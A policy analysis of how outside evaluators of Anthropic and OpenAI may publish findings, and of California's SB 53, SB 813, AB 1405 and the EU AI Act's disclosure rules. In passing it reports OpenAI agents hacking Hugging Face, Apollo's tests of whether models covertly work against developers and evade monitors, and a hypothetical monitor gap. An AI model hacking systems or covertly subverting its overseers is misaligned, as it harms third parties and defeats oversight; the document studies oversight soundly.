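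I think the licence is a weak deterrent when the risk is a rare catastrophe. If the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per system per year, a verifier could approve systems that are 100 times too dangerous and still expect only one catastrophe per 100,000 system-years. The government could almost never tell from outcomes that the verifier had been lenient, so it would have to inspect the verifier's work.

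Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would accredit AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It might inspect their work partly by having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to measure whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The Common Criteria has a partial version of this check, because a certification body reviews the work of whichever laboratory the vendor chooses.

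Insurers might also demand strict reviews, since they would have to pay for disasters. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a field of its own and give insurers a trusted basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. But before 2008, investors relied on credit ratings even though they too stood to lose money on bad loans.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. It seems an oversight body could at least partly fix this by assigning more cases to verifiers whose earlier audits held up when someone repeated them. Verifiers would then compete for the inspectors' approval instead of the developers'.

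Paying reviewers from another source would also help. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, and Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment by the company under audit at AAL-3. But AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has said that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 because it cannot stop companies from using future access to put pressure on evaluators.

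Commercial ties are easier to write rules about. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator belongs to Accenture, which, as NPR noted, also works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. If that work is significant, the arrangement does not meet the open letter's standard for independence. But the letter has no legal force, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their reviewers and have been negotiating over what those reviewers may publish. To stop developers from using future access to influence reviewers, a rule would have to let another body choose the reviewer and require the developer to let them in.

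## What evaluators may publish under their agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI decide by private contract which evaluators get internal access, what those evaluators see and how much they may publish. In September 2026 both companies promised outside evaluators editorial freedom. The agreements that followed vary so much that one evaluator could publish a finding in full while another would need the company's permission to mention the same finding. Separate confidentiality rules apply to what the companies must disclose under California and European law.

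### The Hugging Face report

The promises came after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate on its premises, and they published their account on 26 August. According to that account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

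Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides looked for wording to tell readers roughly what was missing. For example, a bracketed note in the passage on the main model involved explains that OpenAI, to protect intellectual property, removed some context about how it had trained and used the model. The authors state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

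OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Unlike marked redactions, these changes are not visible to readers. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. The statement at the top of the report covers only what OpenAI removed, not what METR and Redwood softened or left out because of that worry.

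The agreed scope also limited what the authors could publish. They answered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Both sides agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The authors' silence on the safeguards therefore does not imply approval.

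OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records of individual agents' actions, and by the end of the third they had about 1,300. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the researchers would have had to publish with much less evidence or not publish at all.

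Wijk and colleagues still thought the exercise set an excellent precedent for outside investigations. It probably did for access, since OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted records and nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth. The publication terms set a weaker precedent, because OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public.

### Promises and negotiations

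In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their companies and give them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

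Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge with four safety measures, one of which committed six companies to independent evaluation. Trump called the pledge "morally binding". The signatories did not settle how companies should conduct the reviews, so a company could keep the pledge and still require its approval for everything its evaluators published.

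Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October, both companies were asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets in their reports or carry them to a rival. They discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses, but AI evaluators often need the confidential information to explain how risky a model is.

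Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

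OpenAI's reply does not rule out significant control over what evaluators publish. A company that cannot reject a report might still redact the evidence that makes it convincing. An evaluator's freedom therefore depends on what counts as confidential and on how much the evaluator can tell readers about the redactions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, a few days after the Reuters report. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers the company is developing.

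| Tier | Access | Anthropic's approval to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Required | Anthropic can make its approval depend on changes |
| Second | More information | Not required | Allowed, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Not required | Much as in the second tier |

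The largest step is from the first tier to the second. A company with an approval right can hold back an entire report, perhaps because it dislikes the tone, whereas a redaction right lets it remove only particular passages, and the evaluator can point to the gaps.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report, so Anthropic's explanation about new firms applies to it only loosely. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic in the meantime.

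METR has much better terms with Anthropic. It can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

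Anthropic can require redactions only within narrowly defined categories. CNA gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. Reuters describes much the same material as off limits to METR. If METR can't see this material, there will rarely be any to redact.

When METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly and describe the nature of the removal without revealing the content. It can judge the redaction by the tests it used in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But readers would then have conflicting accounts from METR and Anthropic, with no arbitrator to decide between them.

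Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair in terms of access, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, could choose its examiner, and it chose METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and called them a first phase. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

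| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring data |
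| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

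Assessors will not all publish the same kind of report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to the newsletter thezvi. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its findings may well make the models safer, but what it publishes is unlikely to be equivalent to an audit.

### Apollo's terms

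Apollo has the most detailed published terms of the four. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers.
2. Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Both reports will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. This is close to reviewing part of a safety case. OpenAI says the assessments complement its own.

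OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

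Apollo cannot publish information it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

One reasonable argument for this rule is that employees misremember things and repeat rumours, so an evaluator who prints a casual remark may mislead readers. A formal attestation also commits the company, which would look bad if the statement later proved false.

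But conversations are most useful for learning what nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a test, and Apollo would struggle to establish that independently. To request an attestation, it would also have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, which in a small team might identify the speaker. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's rule makes such interviews less useful.

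### Objections to the limits on access

Many researchers thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that none of them could read Slack, where employees message each other. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

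Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what assessors examine. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, welcomed the work and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

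OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

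Apollo may have deep access, since it can examine training data and query model versions that OpenAI never released. Critics mainly complain that the access is narrow. An assessor can study one training run thoroughly and never learn that something worse happened in another. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord requires very little. Altman made a more specific promise of employee-like access, which the terms of these agreements do not meet.

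### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the hack.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed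 that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three argued that OpenAI's reasons were pretexts, and Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

OpenAI denied this. It said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that the employees' published letter did not cover. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they generally keep employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

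Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the alleged breach was, and OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not describing it. The remaining employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute partly about what staff told an evaluator, but they don't know exactly what OpenAI considered a breach. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

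In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that the former employees' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Whichever account is true, written rules on what employees may discuss with an assessor would let honest employees speak more freely, and OpenAI would face less suspicion when it punished real leaks. Apollo's approved list and attestation rule partly serve this purpose, but they protect the company's information more clearly than they protect the employee.

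### One finding under different terms

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator discovers that a company's automated monitor, which is meant to check every session in which AI agents do internal work, skipped 8% of sessions for three weeks. The logs also show the cause, but disclosing it would reveal how the monitor picks out suspicious behaviour. An engineer then mentions that managers knew after four days but delayed the repair until after a product launch.

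The table shows what the evaluator could publish if the finding fell within its agreed scope.

| Terms | The 8% gap | Its cause | The engineer's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Only with approval | Only with approval | Only with approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, unless the figure falls in a defined category | Perhaps redacted, and METR could dispute this publicly | Probably, since the reported terms include no attestation rule |
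| Apollo at OpenAI | The conclusion, though OpenAI could redact the figure as confidential | Probably redacted, with a note on the effect | Only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Only if OpenAI chose not to redact it | As for the gap | As for the gap |

Under METR's terms at Anthropic, readers would probably learn that the monitor missed 8% of sessions and that managers may have delayed the repair. Under its terms at OpenAI, Apollo might report only that the monitor did not cover all internal use, and that OpenAI had removed the size of the gap from the report and declined to attest to a relevant statement by an employee. Apollo's readers would know something was wrong but not what share of sessions the monitor had missed.

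A first-tier evaluator that did not get Anthropic's approval might publish nothing. Unless Anthropic let it disclose the refusal, the public could not tell whether a finding had been blocked or the review was unfinished. If Anthropic approved the report with the finding removed, readers would see no problem with the monitor.

A review's scope can also keep evaluators from making the finding at all. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests, so it would have little reason to look at these logs. METR would probably find the gap at OpenAI only if it affected the one training run under review.

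The engineer's remark shows why the attestation rule is hard to judge. Perhaps the engineer was wrong, and managers had postponed the repair because a hasty fix would have broken something else. Apollo might be able to settle the matter if it had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Otherwise, it may have to rely on OpenAI to confirm an account that would embarrass the company.

### Comparing one company with another

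Unequal publication terms can make the more open company look worse. If Anthropic and OpenAI both had the faulty monitor, METR's report on Anthropic could include the figure and the delay, while Apollo's report on OpenAI could include neither. A journalist comparing the reports might reasonably conclude that Anthropic was more careless. Over time, this would discourage companies from granting broad access unless readers took the terms into account.

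The terms also affect how evaluators can use one review as persuasive precedent for another. An evaluator at OpenAI who wanted to apply METR's reasoning about Anthropic's monitor would need to know how large a gap METR had tolerated and why. If Anthropic had redacted the size of the gap, the evaluator could not apply METR's standard and could only copy its verdict.

METR has agreements with both companies, so it is the obvious organisation to compare them. But it can report on risks, incidents and safety practices in general at Anthropic, while OpenAI has so far given it access to one training run.

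METR has applied equal terms before, in its early 2026 study of four companies. Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. The terms were equal partly because they were generous to the companies, each of which could also have withdrawn partway through. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. So even under identical terms, a company that redacted more could look different from one that redacted less.

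The proposed limit on working at two companies would make comparison harder still. The companies have reason to worry, because someone who knows how two rivals train their models could accidentally reveal something. The limit's effect would depend on whether it covered individuals or whole organisations. If it covered organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody with inside access to one company could judge the other by the same standard. METR's November agreement with OpenAI suggests that METR was under no such ban.

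A ban on individuals would be easier to manage because METR could send a separate team to each company. However, differences between their verdicts might then reflect the teams rather than the companies. Both teams could first rate the same invented safety case, with no confidential information, and discuss where their standards differ. Their reports could also list who could block publication, which categories the company could redact, how many passages it removed, and which employees the team could not speak to. METR already proposed openness about access limits and redactions in October, so the main change would be using the same format for both companies.

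## What California and the European Union require to be disclosed

Contracts govern what an evaluator may publish, but California and European law also require developers to disclose information themselves. In California, developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the state receives little of the evidence behind them. In the European Union, the authority receives a developer's full argument, while the public may get only a summary.

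### What developers publish under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

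Each company must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and uses third parties to assess the risks. The company must comply with its framework, but the law doesn't require any particular level of strictness.

With every new model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The law doesn't expressly require the report to include an evaluator's reasoning or conclusion, so it might be enough to say that an outside laboratory ran two of the tests.

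A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. This list is shorter than Anthropic's contractual grounds, which include other confidential business information. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

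Suppose the company behind Alder, the invented model whose filters testers bypassed in three ways, is large enough for the law to apply. It could redact the three methods and state that it had removed attack methods to protect public safety. It would find it harder to justify redacting its month-long delay in fixing one of the flaws, because the delay is probably not a trade secret.

But the law asks only for a summary, so it is easier for the company to leave the delay out. Leaving something out of a summary is not a redaction, so the company would not have to explain it. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

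SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to file the unredacted version with anyone. The five-year retention rule is still useful, because the original should exist if an investigator later has grounds to demand it.

### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through a public records request.

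From 1 January 2027, the office must send the governor and the Legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. No provision in California or European law comes closer to anonymised determinations on AI safety. But the reports will cover incidents, not reviews of safety cases, and aggregation removes most of what a later reviewer would need. For example, readers might learn that models escaped their developers' control four times in a year, but not which safety arguments had ruled this out.

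*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach behind SB 53: the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify what the companies say. For safety cases, the state has little information to check those statements against. It would receive no confidential file on the sale of Alder to the public, because the confidential summaries cover only internal use.

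### Two laws about the reviewers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, lets the state designate reviewers called independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designation. Later in September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish them by 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

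The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

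Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation, so the first reports are unlikely before mid-2028. The reports will summarise the organisation's standards and methods and describe relevant changes to its funding and governance, but they need not include any conclusions about a model. The organisation may redact them on the same grounds as a developer under SB 53, and it must also describe the redactions and keep the originals, as a developer must.

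From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Alder's developer follows its own framework probably counts, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. A review of whether 60 volunteers are enough to support the safety case might not count, so some of the most important work of organisations such as METR could fall outside the law.

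A registered auditor must give the audited company a report containing:

- the scope of the audit, its results and the documents that support them
- possible remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards, if these are within the audit's scope
- anything the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access.

A later reviewer would find such a report very useful, but no provision requires that it be shared with the state, another auditor or the public. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, and the agency can obtain relevant information if it investigates a complaint against the auditor. The public registry will instead describe the auditors' accreditations, the standards they apply and their operating procedures, from which they may redact trade secrets.

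| Law | Who must report | What they report | Who receives it | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The public | Since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Since January 2026 |
| SB 813 | Designated verification organisations | Summaries of standards and methods; changes in funding or governance | Government Operations Agency and Legislature | Annually, from at least 12 months after designation |
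| AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Results, reasons and limitations of each covered audit | The audited company | After each covered audit; registration is compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

Both laws contain weak provisions on consistency. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria and procedures with existing audit standards, as far as practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Existing guidance for AI evaluators does not set an acceptable level of risk, so these provisions may make reviewers' methods more consistent without making their conclusions much more consistent.

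Earlier drafts of SB 813 went further. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that one version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped that presumption, and in August 2026 they also removed a proposed standards commission and the instruction to write state safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August changes but still thought a state framework for verification organisations was premature.

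Under the final law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If someone sued Alder's developer, a judge or jury could therefore take the audit into account. The audit has this legal weight only in deciding a claim about harm, so another organisation reviewing Alder or a rival's model could ignore it.

### What the governor's experts recommended

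Newsom's September order also convened a group of experts to advise on stronger laws. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the proposals they considered included placing a verification organisation inside each frontier company and having SB 53 filings verified.

The Government Operations Agency published its report, written with the group's advice, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises two recommendations that would directly affect reviewers. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own, and independent testing and verification would become mandatory throughout training, development and deployment.

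According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also recommends that the state license verification organisations and be able to revoke their licences. It recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, and that it cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. One of the report's concerns is that audits are accurate and not just for show, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

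Common baseline standards would probably improve consistency the most, though vague ones would not resolve the disagreement over Alder's volunteers. If the state assigned reviewers, developers could not pick a lenient one, and it would be easier to send some files to two reviewers and compare the results.

Reviewers could learn more from each other if they saw each other's work. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argued that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned there that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Sharing might counter this a little, since other evaluators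 would see how little had been done.

None of the recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026.

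The requirement for an outside reviewer comes from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies must show compliance in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

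In addition to their own testing, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see.

A signatory can go without external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the signatory already has good reason to consider acceptable. It can also do so if it looked early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

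This is a duty to have someone test the model, which is narrower than a review of the safety case. An external evaluator could measure how much Alder knows about growing microbes without considering whether a thief might copy the model.

The developer makes its overall argument in a Safety and Security Model Report, which must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margins it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. The report is therefore very close to a safety case. The developer must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time it releases the model. If the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report, it can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy unless national security laws that bind the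 developer require redactions.

The Model Report also includes any available reports from external evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict confidentiality contract between developer and evaluator could therefore keep the evaluator's reasons from the AI Office. But the Commission can ask the developer for any further information it needs to check compliance, so the contract might only delay disclosure.

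The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than trade secrets. Unlike California's law, the Code does not require them to describe each redaction.

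Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary for their task, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it for that task. They can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The article also makes an exception where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

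Article 78 clearly covers independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. It is less clear whether an evaluator hired by the developer is "involved in the application" of the Act, but in practice that evaluator will already have signed a confidentiality agreement.

### One safety case under both laws

Suppose Alder's developer has signed the Code and sells access in both California and the European Union. It hires one outside reviewer, who gets the whole safety case and finds the volunteer trial too weak because nobody attempted the laboratory work. The developer disagrees and releases Alder.

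| | California, December 2026 | European Union, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whatever its contract with the developer allows | Adequate access and information for testing the model; anything more depends on the contract |
| Authority | The published documents, plus confidential summaries about internal use | The full Model Report, with the reviewer's report if confidentiality obligations allow |
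| Public | The developer's framework; summaries of the risk assessments and their results; the extent of outsiders' involvement; a description of any redactions | A summary of the results and safeguards if one is necessary, without sensitive commercial information |

In California, the public might learn only that an outside organisation had reviewed the trial. If the developer implied that the reviewer had approved the trial, that could be an unlawful misleading statement, but the developer would be in a stronger legal position if it said nothing about the reviewer's opinion.

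In the EU, officials could read the developer's argument and probably the objection to it. If they thought the objection was right, they could ask for more evidence, evaluate Alder themselves, or require the developer to reduce the risk. The public summary might closely resemble California's. In both places, another reviewer would probably have nothing to cite as persuasive precedent unless the first reviewer's contract allowed it to publish its reasons.

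### What an authority could do with every file

An authority can make reviews more consistent even if it keeps all the files secret, because it can see disagreements between reviewers that no one else can. Suppose a rival company submits a Model Report for a similar model, Birch. Birch's reviewer accepted a written exercise with 40 volunteers, fewer than in the trial that Alder's reviewer rejected. According to both public summaries, an external evaluator examined the biological risk. An official with both files could see that the two reviewers had applied different standards, but someone who had read only the summaries could not.

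The official could ask Birch's developer why the exercise was sufficient. The developer might have a good answer, for example that Birch performed so badly on simpler tests that a large trial would have been pointless. If not, the Commission could publish guidance that a written exercise alone cannot show that a model gives novices little practical help. Future reviewers could follow the guidance without learning anything about Alder or Birch. The technical decisions published under the Common Criteria in the United States work much the same way.

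The drawback is that outsiders would have to trust the authority. They could read the guidance but not check whether officials applied it equally to a large company and a small one. The authority might also be consistently wrong, and few people would be able to notice because the files would be closed.

The EU is well placed to compare external evaluators' conclusions, since the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Act also requires the European AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, to help the Commission and national authorities achieve the "consistent and effective application" of the Act. But neither the Act nor the Code of Practice requires the AI Office to compare evaluators' conclusions, find out why they differ or publish what it learns.

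The duty to delete information could even make consistent reviews harder. If the AI Office obtained Alder's file to check Alder's compliance, it might have to delete the file before the next similar case arrived. Officials could perhaps keep a short note of the issue and how they resolved it, without the confidential details. Such notes would be an internal version of anonymised determinations, and the AI Office would have to decide how much detail Article 78 allows in them.

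In California, no authority reads every file. The agency that designates verification organisations will learn about their methods, and the Office of Emergency Services will learn about incidents and internal use, but neither would have the reviewers' conclusions. Mandatory verification could change this if the new law also required reviewers to send their full reports to the state.

### Whether an earlier conclusion counts later

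Neither California nor EU law makes one reviewer's conclusion binding on another, or requires anyone to publish anonymised determinations. Article 78 protects confidential information, but the AI Office could probably publish an anonymised determination that revealed none, as long as it was sure that readers couldn't work out a secret from the text.

The Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models lets a developer rely on an earlier conclusion in some cases. If Alder went through the full process in March, its developer could release a slightly less capable version in September without a new external evaluation. This would be allowed only if the developer knew of no difference that might raise the risk and the new version scored no higher than Alder on the relevant benchmarks. The reference model, here Alder, will usually be one of the developer's own, because the developer needs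 detailed knowledge of it.

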